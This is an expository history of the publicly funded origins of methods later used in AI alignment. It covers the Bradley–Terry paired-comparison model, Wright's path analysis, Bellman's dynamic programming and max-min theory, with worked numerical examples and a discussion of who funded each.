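# Public-science origins of techniques later used in AI alignment

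## What it means for an alignment method to come from public science

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers or users intend. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, divides alignment into forward alignment (training a system to behave as intended) and backward alignment (gathering evidence about whether it does and governing it accordingly). An alignment method is a technique for either one.

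Several current AI alignment methods rest on mathematics older than the field. Statisticians worked out how to rank foods from tasters' choices, and their formula now helps train chatbots. Air Force contractors studied how a machine might learn from reward. Other parts of the mathematics come from work on animal breeding, weapons planning and proofs about computer programs. Governments, mostly the US government, paid for much of this research.

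### Neural networks and language models

Most systems that concern alignment researchers are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds the results, transforms the total and passes it on. The weights are the network's parameters, and a large model has billions of them.

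Nobody sets the parameters by hand. Developers choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. A computer then calculates, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process many times. This procedure is gradient descent. With θ for the parameters, L(θ) for the loss and η for the size of the step, one step is

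θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

where ∇L, the gradient, is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) describes training as adjusting the model's parameters to reduce its prediction error until it is very good at predicting the next token. The model writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

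A network that has only learned to continue text, however well, will continue a false or abusive passage with more falsehood or abuse. Developers therefore add a second stage of training, first on examples of requests with suitable answers and then on judgments, from people or other models, about which answers are better. The best-known technique of this stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for the kind of output people prefer.

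### Five lineages

A lineage is the documented chain of papers and people that connects an early result to a later method. Five lineages matter most for this report.

| Lineage | Early result | Date | Payer | Later use in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired comparison and preference learning | Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns choices between two items into a score for each item | 1952 | US Department of Agriculture (contract on record for a companion paper) | Scoring a language model's answers from people's choices |
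| Reinforcement learning | Dynamic programming, a method for planning over many steps; later, rules for learning by trial and error | 1950s; from 1977 | US Air Force, later also the National Science Foundation | Training a language model to earn higher scores |
| Causal inference | Sewall Wright's path diagrams, which represent causes as arrows between variables | 1921 | US Department of Agriculture, as Wright's employer | Changing a model's internal activity to find out what it controls |
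| Formal verification | Robert Floyd's method for proving that a program meets its specification | 1967 | US Department of Defense | Proving that software or a network stays within stated limits |
| Adversarial robustness | John Danskin's theorem on problems in which one side optimises against another | 1966–1967 | US military planning research | Training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail |

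Where a history of these techniques starts is partly a matter of choice, and the choice affects who gets the credit. In *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, published in Communications of the ACM, Andrew Barto, who shared the 2024 Turing Award with Richard Sutton for their work on reinforcement learning, traces the field's basic ideas to psychologists' theories of animal learning. He also says that he and Sutton were strongly influenced by the checkers program of Arthur Samuel, who worked at IBM. The first funder is therefore IBM if the history starts with Samuel, but the Air Force if it starts with Barto's own first project.

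### Who pays for research, and on what terms

A mission agency is a public body that funds research to serve its own task, such as defence or agriculture. It often does so by contract, agreeing with researchers on an objective, a period and a final report. *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence* (Barto and Sutton, 1981) is the report from one such contract. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Avionics Laboratory at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base funded the work at the University of Massachusetts from September 1977 to August 1980. The objective was to find out whether "goal-seeking" elements could serve as components of machines for image understanding, speech recognition and decision making. Harry Klopf, an Air Force scientist whose theory of the brain had inspired the project, signed the report as project engineer.

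Barto recalls that under the contract the Air Force asked only for annual reports and a final report, and that the professors in charge left him and the students almost entirely free. Although the money was military, it paid for foundational research, meaning work on general theory or methods without a particular product in view.

With an investigator-initiated grant, a researcher proposes a problem and an agency pays for work on it, usually after other scientists have reviewed the proposal. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which Congress created in 1950 to support basic research, works mainly this way. A government laboratory employs scientists directly, as the Air Force did with Klopf. Company laboratories also employ scientists, but they use the firm's revenue and may publish the results or keep them private. Philanthropic money comes from charities, foundations and individual donors.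 Their grants can look much like NSF's, but they choose their own causes and don't answer to a legislature.

A single paper can have both public and private funders, with no way to calculate how much credit each deserves. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) acknowledged two grants to Barto, one from the NSF and one from the Air Force, in their paper on reinforcement learning as a form of control engineering. Sutton was then an employee of GTE Laboratories, a telephone company's research arm.

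### How to establish a payer

The usual evidence of public funding is a line in the paper itself. In a footnote to *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, Bradley (1953) stated that he had prepared the article under a contract with the Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Agricultural Economics, and gave the project number. This is good evidence about the 1953 article but weaker evidence about the 1952 paper in which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry set out their model, although the article discusses that model and dates from the same period. Nearly thirty years later, in the preface to *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) wrote that much of his material came out of research that the Office of Naval Research had sponsored at Florida State University and, earlier, at Virginia Polytechnic Institute. The two statements can both be true, because a line of work often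 outlasts any one sponsor, but neither establishes who paid for the 1952 paper.

Databases are of limited help in finding out who paid for a paper. According to infoDOCKET's *Characterization, Description, and Considerations For the use of Funding Acknowledgement Data* (2016), nobody indexed acknowledgements on a broad scale until the Web of Science, a catalogue of scientific papers, began doing so in 2008. For older work, one generally has to check the paper itself. Even for recent work, databases can differ. Leiden Madtrics' *Acknowledging the Difficulties* compared how four of them recorded the acknowledgements of a single biology article, which named a grant from the American Heart Association and the use of an X-ray facility supported by a Department of Energy contract. Web of Science listed only the department, and Crossref listed only the heart association. Scopus split the department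 into three separate funders, and Dimensions added a laboratory that the text never mentions. Part of the problem is that a count of "funders" doesn't distinguish the association's grant for the study from the department's support for a facility that the biologists used.

Contract numbers are more exact than sponsors' names, and historians can use them to link documents. *Learning and Problem Solving with Multilayer Connectionist Systems* (Anderson, 1986), a doctoral dissertation at Massachusetts, lists three Air Force contracts. One of them, F33615-77-C-1191, also supported the 1981 report, which connects the dissertation to the original project. Historians can't tell from the number how much money was paid or what the university contributed. Barto and Sutton thanked their department's faculty for access to up-to-date computing tools, a form of support that had no contract number.

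Recollections can supply details that the paperwork omits, such as how closely a sponsor watched, but they are less reliable on who paid for what. Barto recalls in Communications of the ACM that the Air Force project and later NSF grants supported Sutton and Charles Anderson as graduate students. Anderson's 1986 dissertation credits only the Air Force. The two accounts do not strictly conflict, because an acknowledgement can leave out a source, but the dissertation deserves more weight on its own funding than a memory several decades old. Barto was also writing for a series defending federal research funding, which gave him a reason to mention both agencies.

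Sponsors' own histories need the most caution. NSF's *Reinforcement Learning* gives, as an example of NSF-supported research, 1980s experiments in which a computer learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. It credits NSF with early support for Barto and Sutton but does not mention the Air Force, which funded the start of their project in 1977.

### How strong a link is

Tracing an alignment method to public science requires knowing both who funded the early result and how that result is connected to the later method. The strength of that connection varies a good deal.

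The strongest kind of link is direct reuse, where the later method contains the earlier equation, theorem or algorithm. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) describe two examples in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. RLHF usually relies on a reward model, which is trained to predict which outputs people prefer. The practice of training it on pairs of answers derives from the Bradley–Terry model. The reinforcement learning methods that then use the reward model's scores depend on the Bellman equation, which comes from dynamic programming. Anyone can check such a link by comparing the formulas and following the citations.

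The citations are necessary because people can discover the same formula independently. Bradley acknowledged that Ernst Zermelo had apparently been the first to propose the Bradley-Terry model, in 1929, for ranking chess players, and that Lester Ford proposed it independently in 1957. Reward models use the same equation as Zermelo, but this doesn't show that their designers found it in his paper.

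Ideas also spread through people and their training. The Air Force contract paid for a postdoctoral researcher, Barto, and for students who continued work on the subject. Sutton's 1984 dissertation developed temporal-difference learning, which improves a prediction by comparing it with a later one, and Barto and Sutton's 1998 textbook taught the subject to many others. Elizabeth Mynatt, a computer scientist who co-chaired a 2020 National Academies report on how computing research reaches industry, says in Communications of the ACM's *Federal Funding Supports the Flow of Innovation* that universities are an efficient channel for new ideas because they educate people as well as doing research. These links are real but hard to measure, because a researcher has many teachers and a grant acknowledgement doesn't show which of them mattered.

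Resemblance alone is the weakest link between an alignment method and earlier public science. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, is the problem of inferring an agent's reward from its behavior. Lambert and colleagues call it highly related to learning a reward model, yet they find little mention of it in the RLHF literature, which they attribute to how engineers arrived at a stable version of RLHF. Two methods can address nearly the same problem without one descending from the other, so a historian needs a citation, a shared author or some other trace of contact to claim descent.

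### Used, needed, or the best choice

Even if every link in a lineage is direct reuse and every funder is on record, the lineage shows only that alignment researchers used publicly funded work, not that they needed it. The counterfactual contribution of the early work is whatever would have been missing or delayed if nobody had funded it, and acknowledgements don't record that.

Zermelo derived the formula behind the Bradley–Terry model 23 years before Bradley and Terry, and Ford derived it independently five years after them, so AI researchers would very likely have had some version of it without any agricultural contract. Bradley and Terry built a working method around the formula, with significance tests and printed tables of estimates for small experiments. If public money made a difference, it probably affected how soon and how widely people used the model.

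Reinforcement learning looks like a stronger example of a method that needed public funding. Barto argues in Communications of the ACM that only basic-research funding could have supported the first project, because Klopf's theory was so far outside the mainstream. This is plausible, but Barto benefited from that funding. Testing his claim would require finding out who else was working on learning from reward at the time and estimating how far they would have got.

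Another weakness of histories that work backwards from a success is that they leave out failures. The report that Mynatt co-chaired traced more than 800 examples of ideas moving between university research, industrial research and commercial products. Such a collection leaves out projects whose ideas were never taken up, however much they cost. Mynatt also puts NSF's share of basic research funding in computer science at around 80%. When one agency pays for that much of a field's research, most ideas in the field will trace back to its funding, even if it picks projects at random.

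It is even harder to decide whether funding the early work was the best choice, because that means comparing it with everything else the money could have bought. Economists' estimates of the average return to research help only indirectly, because they seldom count safety as a benefit. The safety benefit is also hard to isolate. Lambert and colleagues describe RLHF as a technique that makes language models easier to use and more effective, which is a commercial gain whatever its effect on alignment. Methods that advance both safety and general capability are usually called dual use.

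A fair verdict also has to rest on what the funder could have known at the time. Barto compares research funding to the reinforcement learning problem of balancing exploiting what already works against exploring what might work better, and argues that agencies need to do both. But the value of exploration shows late. Barto says few papers cited the group's work at first, so a programme manager who went by citations in the 1980s would have had little reason to keep paying for it.

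## 1921–1959: Path diagrams and paired comparisons in agricultural statistics

The US Department of Agriculture paid for statistical work to solve practical problems. Livestock breeders needed to know how much of the difference between animals came from heredity, which led to path analysis, a method for estimating the strength of causes from correlations. The Bradley–Terry model grew out of food researchers' need for a reliable way to find out which of two samples people preferred.

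### Wright's guinea pigs

Sewall Wright took a doctorate in genetics at Harvard and in 1915 joined the department in Washington, where he became senior animal husbandman. According to Crow's *Sewall Wright* (1994), he took over a colony of guinea pigs there, some from lines in which brothers and sisters had mated for many generations. Wright wanted to explain, among other things, why their coats differed.

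A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities vary together. Litter mates have similar coats, but they share parents and a womb, and the coefficient does not separate the two influences. *Sewall Wright, path analysis and d-separation* (2016) reprints the opening of Wright's "Correlation and Causation" (1921), where he complained that a correlation is "merely the resultant of all connecting paths of influence". He proposed measuring each path separately by combining the correlations with what the researcher already knew about the causes.

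Dong (2024), in *Wright's path analysis*, works through the coat problem, which Wright had published a year earlier. Wright assumed that an animal's coat pattern depends on its heredity, on the environment it shares with its litter and on irregularities in its own development. He drew these causes as arrows leading to the coat, using pictures of guinea pigs in place of variable names. Each arrow has a path coefficient, which measures how many standard deviations the effect moves when that cause moves by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. If h, e and d are the coefficients for heredity, environment and development, and the three causes are independent, then

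h² + e² + d² = 1

so each square is the share of the variation that one cause accounts for.

To get the correlation between two variables, Wright multiplied the coefficients along each path connecting them and added up the products. A path may run backwards along arrows to a common cause and then forwards, but never forwards and then backwards, because two causes of the same effect need not be correlated. Litter mates are connected through each parent and through their shared environment. When mating is random, Mendel's laws imply that each parent contributes h²/4, so the correlation between litter mates is h²/2 + e². A parent comes from a different litter, so its correlation with its offspring is only h²/2. The difference between the two correlations gives e², the share of variation due to the shared environment, and the remainder is d², the share due to developmental irregularity. Wright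 concluded that in a randomly mated group heredity accounted for 42.2% of the variation in coat pattern and developmental irregularity for 57.5%, which left almost nothing for the shared environment.

The department deserves less credit for path analysis than Wright's job title suggests. According to *Sewall Wright, path analysis and d-separation*, he invented it in graduate school, and so at a private university. But the department paid his salary while he developed it, supplied years of breeding records and published the 1921 paper.

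### What the arrows add to the numbers

Geary (1975), in *The Method of Path Coefficients and OLS Regression*, reworks a simpler example from a paper that Wright published in 1934. Guinea pigs from large litters weigh less at birth. Large litters also arrive earlier, which could be part of the reason. The correlation of birth weight with litter size is −0.66 and with length of gestation +0.56, while litter size and gestation correlate at −0.48. Let l be the direct effect of litter size on weight and g the direct effect of gestation. Wright's rule gives two equations:

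−0.66 = l − 0.48g
0.56 = g − 0.48l

Solving the equations gives l = −0.51 and g = 0.32. The correlation of −0.66 between litter size and weight is therefore the sum of a direct part, −0.51, and a part through gestation, −0.48 × 0.32 = −0.15. Wright concluded that litter size affects weight more than three times as strongly through growth as through early birth.

This conclusion depends on the arrow from litter size to gestation, which Wright based on his knowledge of guinea pigs. If the arrow ran the other way, the arithmetic would be identical, but the −0.15 would be a correlation due to gestation's influence on both litter size and weight, not an effect of litter size. A breeder who changed the size of litters could then expect only the −0.51. Geary adds that the two causes together explain only about half of the variation in birth weight, which Wright's calculation does not show.

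Wright's most ambitious application of his method was outside biology, and it showed how general the method was. For *Corn and Hog Correlations* (Wright 1925), a department bulletin, he calculated 510 correlations by hand. Crow reports that Wright could account for 80% of the variation in hog production and prices, mainly from changes in the corn crop and suitable time lags. The department, a mission agency that had employed Wright to study animals, held the bulletin back because economics seemed an improper subject for an animal husbandman. It was published only after Henry Wallace persuaded his father, the secretary of agriculture, to intervene.

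When Wright returned to the hog market in 1934, he had to separate the effect of price on supply from its effect on demand. He assumed that the previous year's corn crop affected the supply of hogs but not the demand for pork, so price changes after a good or bad crop would show how buyers respond to supply. Geary points out that the algebra does not distinguish supply from demand, and that swapping the two labels would have implied that people buy slightly more pork when it costs more. Wright used outside knowledge to assign the labels, as he had with the guinea pigs.

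### Criticism and neglect

"Correlation and Causation" appeared in the department's semimonthly journal, where few statisticians would have looked for a new method. A catalogue entry for the Agriculture Department (1921) lists it among articles on tobacco wilt, sugar beet silage and the bacteria of leguminous plants.

The one notable critic was Henry Niles, a follower of the British statistician Karl Pearson. Pearson had argued that science should replace the idea of causation with correlation. Dong describes two objections that Niles published in the journal Genetics in 1922 and 1923. Niles argued that causation was only correlation, since nobody had proved any necessity in the laws of nature. He also argued that no simple diagram could represent the real causes of anything, because each cause has causes of its own, back through the history of the universe. Niles also produced examples in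 which path coefficients took impossible values, but he had left the arrowheads off his diagrams, and the method does not work without them.

The objection about endless causes was the serious one. Wright replied only that in practice one can isolate part of the universe satisfactorily. Later work on causal models, including Judea Pearl's calculus, provided a justification that Wright could not have given in 1923. A diagram can leave out earlier causes as long as the variables at its edges are statistically independent of one another.

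Wright's methods were more neglected than controversial in their first decades, although Denis and Legerski write in *Causal modeling and the origins of path analysis* that their adoption provoked great controversy. Dong finds hardly any critics besides Niles before 1950, and hardly any users in other fields apart from two educational psychologists. Crow says that few people outside animal breeding used the method between 1920 and 1960, partly because nobody can apply it mechanically, since the user has to have a hypothesis and draw it as a diagram.

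Dong argues that the delay was unavoidable because Pearson was influential, the diagrams were unfamiliar, and statisticians had not yet begun to reason from explicit models of how data arise. The history of animal breeding is some evidence against this. Jay Lush of Iowa State University taught Wright's methods to students from all over the world, and the methods spread quickly. But breeders had an advantage that most scientists lacked, because a pedigree shows which way the arrows in a path diagram should point.

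### Comparing two samples at a time

According to *Sensory Methods for Measuring Differences in Food Quality* (1951), a Department of Agriculture bulletin, food laboratories chose judges, prepared samples and set up rating scales so differently that their results might not agree. In his 1953 article on taste testing, Bradley explained that numerical scores made this worse because judges use different parts of a scale and get tired. Two food researchers had also repeatedly seen a wide gap between the scores of two samples shrink when a better third sample was added. A paired comparison avoids scales because the taster only has to say which of two samples is better.

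In 1927 Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, proposed a theory of how people compare two items. He suggested that each item produces a sensation whose strength varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, and that people choose the item with the stronger sensation. Zermelo's work on rating chess players appeared in 1929. Bradley and Terry developed their 1952 model in Virginia, where Bradley was at the state's agricultural experiment station.

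The contract that Bradley named in 1953 came under the Research and Marketing Act, a 1946 law that expanded research on selling farm products. His bibliography also lists four reports on taste testing to the Bureau of Agricultural Economics between 1950 and 1952, the last three written with Terry, so the bureau's contract probably supported the 1952 paper as well. Consulting on product evaluation for a private company, General Foods, also stimulated much of Bradley's research.

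### Deriving the formula

Suppose that each item has a positive worth, w, and that the odds of item i beating item j equal the ratio of their worths. If P is the probability that i wins, then

P / (1 − P) = w_i / w_j

and solving for P gives the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i beats j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

Only the ratios of the worths matter, so Bradley and Terry made them add up to 1. A score s_i = log w_i is often more convenient. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by w_i gives

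P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

which is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give each item a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives the better item 73%, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. The reward models that developers later trained on people's choices between answers use this form.

Bradley showed that the model is very close to Thurstone's, and thanked the statistician R. A. Fisher for a suggestion. Replacing Thurstone's bell curve with a slightly different one gives exactly the logistic formula. Bradley wrote in 1982 that the two models give very similar results in practice, and mentioned a comparison on typewriter carbon paper.

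For four items, the Bradley–Terry model has only three free numbers, because the fourth worth follows from the other three. A table with a separate probability for each of the six pairs could describe any pattern of choices, but the model requires odds to multiply. If A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1. The model therefore cannot represent a group of people who usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

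### Four versions of one product

Bradley's 1982 report illustrates the method with a taste test of four versions of a product, using data Otto Dykstra had published in 1960. Tasters made 372 comparisons but never compared versions 3 and 4 with each other. Statisticians fit the worths by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. At those values, each version's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

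No direct formula gives the answer, so the calculation repeatedly corrects an initial guess, here a worth of 0.25 for each of the four products. For each product, a round of correction divides the number of comparisons with each rival by the sum of the two current worths, adds up the results, and divides the product's wins by this total. Product 2 won 205 of its 261 comparisons, so its new value is 205 ÷ (261 ÷ 0.5) = 0.393, or 0.409 after rescaling so that all four add up to 1. About ten rounds usually give four correct decimals. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that the procedure always converges, provided the comparisons connect all the items suitably.

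The final worths are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143 for products 1 to 4. Product 2 should therefore beat product 1 with probability 0.519 ÷ (0.519 + 0.108), or about 83%. That is roughly 116 wins in 140 trials, compared with the 112 it won.

| Pair | Comparisons | Observed wins for the first | Predicted wins for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 140 | 112 | 115.9 |
| 2 against 3 | 63 | 46 | 43.7 |
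| 2 against 4 | 58 | 47 | 45.5 |
| 3 against 1 | 54 | 39 | 36.7 |
| 4 against 1 | 57 | 34 | 32.5 |
| 3 against 4 | 0 | none | 62% of any trials |

Bradley's test of the model's fit gives a statistic of 2.02. If the model were exactly right, chance would produce a discrepancy at least this large about 36% of the time, so the data give no reason to reject it. A single scale is useful because it can also predict comparisons that nobody made, such as product 3 against product 4 in the last row. That prediction depends on the assumption that one scale fits all the pairs.

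### Two judges of roast pork

A single scale can also hide disagreement between people. In an example that Bradley's report repeats from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, two judges compared roasts from hogs on three diets. Each judge compared every pair of diets five times.

| | Wins for diet 1 | Wins for diet 2 | Wins for diet 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Judge 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Both | 8 | 12 | 10 |

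The test for a difference between the diets compares the fitted model with one in which every choice is a fair coin toss. Let B be the negative logarithm of the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data, so that a smaller B means a better fit. The coin-toss model gives N log 2 for N choices, and the test statistic is twice the difference, 2N log 2 − 2B. The pooled data have N = 30 and B = 20.2565, which gives 1.08. Chance alone would produce a value that high more than half the time, so the diets appear to matter little in the pooled data.

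Fitting the judges separately gives B values of 6.7166 and 9.2895. Twice the improvement over the pooled fit is 2 × (20.2565 − 6.7166 − 9.2895) = 8.50. A value this large would occur by chance only about 1.4% of the time if the judges had the same tastes. The two statistics add up to 9.58, nearly all of it from disagreement between the judges. These probabilities are rough because the test assumes larger samples.

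The pooled worths predict that diet 2 will beat diet 1 in 63% of comparisons. The figure is 90% for judge 1 alone and 36% for judge 2, so the pooled figure describes neither judge. Bradley and Terry's method included a test for this problem, but an analyst had to keep the judges' results separate to use it.

### Luce's axiom

Bradley and Terry had arrived at their formula by extending the simple case of two items. In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce gave a deeper reason for it. His choice axiom implies that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. If a diner picks beef over pork at 2 to 1, adding fish to the menu may reduce orders for both but must leave the ratio at 2 to 1.

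The Bradley–Terry model follows from this as long as no choice is certain. We can pick any item r as a reference and define the worth w_i of every other item i as its odds of beating r. When i, j and r are offered together, the axiom keeps the odds of choosing i over r at w_i and j over r at w_j, so the odds of choosing i over j are w_i/w_j. By the axiom, these odds stay the same when r is removed. For a larger menu, the probability of choosing an item is its worth divided by the total worth of everything on offer. Bradley notes that a model he and Terry proposed in 1952 for ranking three items agrees with the axiom.

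The axiom also shows where the model will fail. Suppose the new dish is a second beef dish, almost identical to the first. It will take most of its orders from people who would have chosen the first beef dish, so the odds between that dish and pork will change.

### What repeated discovery implies about a grant

Bradley wrote that various authors "discovered and rediscovered" the basic model. Zermelo and Ford both found it, Luce reached the same formula from a principle about choice, and Thurstone had come very close before any of them. The formula is about the simplest one that turns worths into probabilities, so people who needed to rank things from comparisons kept finding it, and it can't be credited mainly to any single grant.

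Zermelo's paper had done little to bring the formula into use in food research by the time Bradley and Terry wrote theirs. Bradley complained in 1953 that mathematical statisticians wrote for one another and that good methods could take a long time to reach the people who needed them. He recommended publishing an applied paper alongside each theoretical one, and the article that the Bureau of Agricultural Economics paid for was an attempt to reach those people. By 1976 a bibliography of paired comparisons ran to some 400 references, though it is impossible to say how many of them owed anything to the bureau.

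Path analysis looks harder to replace. Nobody seems to have reinvented Wright's diagrams before the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan revived his method in 1966. The field did not depend on Wright alone, though, because the statistician Jerzy Neyman had published a different approach to causal inference in 1923. The case for public funding is also weaker because Wright apparently had the idea before the department hired him.

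### What a funder could have known in 1959

By 1959, the Department of Agriculture could have justified both lines of work by their practical results alone. Wright's methods had helped make animal breeding a quantitative science, and paired comparisons had given food laboratories a usable test. Much of the related work had come from private institutions, including Harvard and the University of Chicago. Thurstone had worked at Chicago, and Wright moved there in 1926.

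Nothing in 1959 suggested that either method would matter to machine learning. Paired comparison had a growing number of users and a new theoretical foundation, but path analysis had found few users outside animal breeding in almost forty years. A reviewer at the time would have had more reason to drop path analysis than to expect sociologists to adopt it in 1966.

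## 1945–1967: Dynamic programming and max-min theory in military planning

The US armed forces paid mathematicians to study decisions, and two results of that work matter for AI alignment. Reinforcement learning depends on dynamic programming, a method for choosing a series of actions when each one affects later choices. Max-min theory deals with choices that an opponent will see and exploit. It produced a theorem that researchers later cited to justify adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs chosen to make it fail.

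### Bellman at RAND

According to INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*, Project RAND began in December 1945 as a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company, so that scientists would keep helping with military planning after the war. In 1948 it became a separate non-profit corporation with the approval of the Air Force's chief of staff.

Richard Bellman, a tenured mathematician at Stanford, spent the summer of 1949 as a consultant at RAND. *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* (Dreyfus, 2002) reprints his account. Bellman asked a colleague, Ed Paxson, what RAND was interested in, and Paxson suggested multistage decision processes. One early problem came from the analysis of repeated military strikes. Bellman noticed that its solution was easiest to state as a rule for what to do next, which he had never seen in an equation before. He came to call such a rule a policy, a term reinforcement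 learning researchers still use.

*Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing* (Klein, 2007) quotes a 1956 remark by Dreyfus that "programming" "means allocation"; the term did not refer to writing code. Bellman recalled choosing the name "dynamic programming" in the autumn of 1950 to hide that he was doing mathematics. By his account, the secretary of defense, Charles Wilson, turned red at the word "research", whereas not even a congressman could object to "dynamic programming". But Wilson took office only in January 1953, so the story is better evidence of how RAND's mathematicians saw their sponsors than of how the method got its name.

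### The Bellman equation

Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, starts from a system whose state a set of numbers describes, and in which someone has to make decisions at certain times. A Markov decision process is the standard form of this problem. It consists of:

- a set of states, s;
- a set of actions, a;
- a reward, R(s, a), for taking an action in a state;
- the probability, P(s′ | s, a), that the action leads to each possible next state s′;
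- a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of later rewards.

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the system's earlier history makes no difference. The aim is to make the expected value of the discounted total as large as possible:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + …)

The part in brackets is the total for the same problem starting one step later. Bellman's principle of optimality is that, whatever the first action, the later ones must be the best available from the state it leads to. If V(s) is the highest expected total from state s, then

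V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

where the sum covers all possible next states. This is the Bellman equation. It replaces a search through every possible sequence of actions with one equation for each state. When a colleague objected that the principle was not rigorous, Bellman answered that it was not even precise, and that a good principle should guide the intuition.

### A machine with two states

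Suppose a machine is either in good order or worn, and each day its owner decides whether to run or repair it. The discount factor is 0.8.

| State | Action | Reward | State the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Run | 12 | Good or worn, with equal probability |
| Worn | Run | 3 | Worn |
| Worn | Repair | −2 | Good |

One possible policy is never to repair the machine. Its values satisfy

V(worn) = 3 + 0.8 V(worn)
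V(good) = 12 + 0.8 [½ V(good) + ½ V(worn)]

so V(worn) = 15 and V(good) = 30. Now suppose that the owner of a worn machine repairs it once and then goes back to the old policy. This is worth −2 + 0.8 × 30 = 22, which is more than 15, so the policy should change. If the owner always repairs a worn machine, the first equation becomes V(worn) = −2 + 0.8 V(good), and the solution is V(worn) = 30 and V(good) = 40. Running the worn machine for a day would now give 3 + 0.8 × 30 = 27, which is less than 30. No change helps any more, so these values satisfy the Bellman equation and the policy is the best one.

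This procedure is policy iteration, which Ronald Howard set out in *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960). It alternates between calculating the value of the current policy and switching to any action that looks better under those values. It must stop because every switch improves the policy, and a problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many policies. Bellman had already stressed the importance of "approximation in strategy space", or improving a guess at the policy, in *Computational Problems in the Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1953).

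The alternative is to guess the values and repeatedly put them through the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. If both guesses are zero, the values for a good and a worn machine are 12 and 3 after one round and 18 and 7.6 after two. After 20 rounds they are still about 0.4 too low, whereas policy iteration reached the exact answer after one change of policy.

The discount factor can change the decision. A repair costs 5 today because the owner loses 2 instead of earning 3. With a discount factor of 0.8, a good machine is worth 15 more than a worn one if the owner never repairs, and 15 tomorrow is worth 12 today, more than the repair costs. With a discount factor of 0.4, the same policy would make a good machine worth 16.25 and a worn one 5. The difference of 11.25 tomorrow would be worth only 4.5 today, less than the repair costs, so the owner should leave the machine worn.

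### Why few large problems were solvable

The Bellman equation has to hold in every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables needed to describe one. A depot with one repair crew and 50 different machines, each in one of two conditions, has 2⁵⁰ states, or more than a quadrillion. Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. It limited exact dynamic programming to problems whose states could be described by a few numbers, and later methods such as temporal-difference learning got around it only by estimating values from experience.

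The planner also has to know the rewards and probabilities in advance. Bellman thought this was why mathematics did so little for the problems of society, where, he wrote, "we don't even know how to make our objectives reasonably precise". The Bellman equation takes the reward as given, so it can't correct a reward that fails to express what people want. This is a central difficulty in alignment, and Bellman identified a version of it long before the field existed. Lambert and colleagues add that the guarantees of the Markov decision process depend on the environment's behavior not changing.

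### Who paid for dynamic programming

Bellman wrote that the Air Force employed RAND, which is good evidence about who funded the programme as a whole. According to INFORMS's *Richard Bellman at RAND*, he joined the staff in 1953, stayed until 1965 and wrote more than 300 RAND documents. It is harder to establish who funded individual papers. The 1953 paper on computational problems, for example, belongs to a series that RAND says authors usually prepared on their own time. Howard's book is essential to the lineage, but Bellman's ties to the Air Force are not evidence of who paid for it.

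Historians disagree about whether Cold War money diverted science from its course. Hounshell (1997) reports one side's argument that military funding generously supplemented research already under way. Bellman's career fits that view poorly. He had wanted to work on analytic number theory since he was sixteen, and he gave up a tenured post at Stanford to stay at RAND. He also admitted that he had failed to solve his problems in number theory, so he might have changed subject anyway. But RAND gave him the subject of dynamic programming, so the Air Force's counterfactual contribution to it looks larger than the Department of Agriculture's to the Bradley–Terry formula.

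### Deciding against the worst case

Bellman's planner knows how likely each outcome is. The statistician Abraham Wald had considered what to do without such probabilities. His minimax rule is to find the greatest loss that each available decision could lead to, and then choose the decision for which that loss is smallest:

min over d of [max over s of L(d, s)]

where L(d, s) is the loss from decision d if the true situation is s. The rule gives a guarantee, but the guarantee can be expensive. It prefers a certain loss of 10 to a one-in-a-million chance of losing 11. This caution makes more sense when an opponent is choosing s and wants the loss to be large.

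*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) traces its formulation to Wald's papers of 1939 and 1945. Wald worked on military problems at Columbia University during the war, but the 1939 paper came earlier, so the original idea did not come from that work.

John Danskin met a problem of this type at RAND in about 1951. Danskin (1967), in *The Theory of Max-Min and its Application to Weapons Allocation Problems*, describes it. One side divides its anti-missile defences among several cities, and the other side observes the division before aiming its missiles. If F(x, y) is the value of what survives when the defender chooses x and the attacker chooses y, the defender has to find

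max over x of [min over y of F(x, y)]

In a 1966 article on max-min theory, Danskin explained that ordinary game theory does not cover this case because the defender must build "in concrete" long before the battle, and the attacker then acts with full knowledge of what is there.

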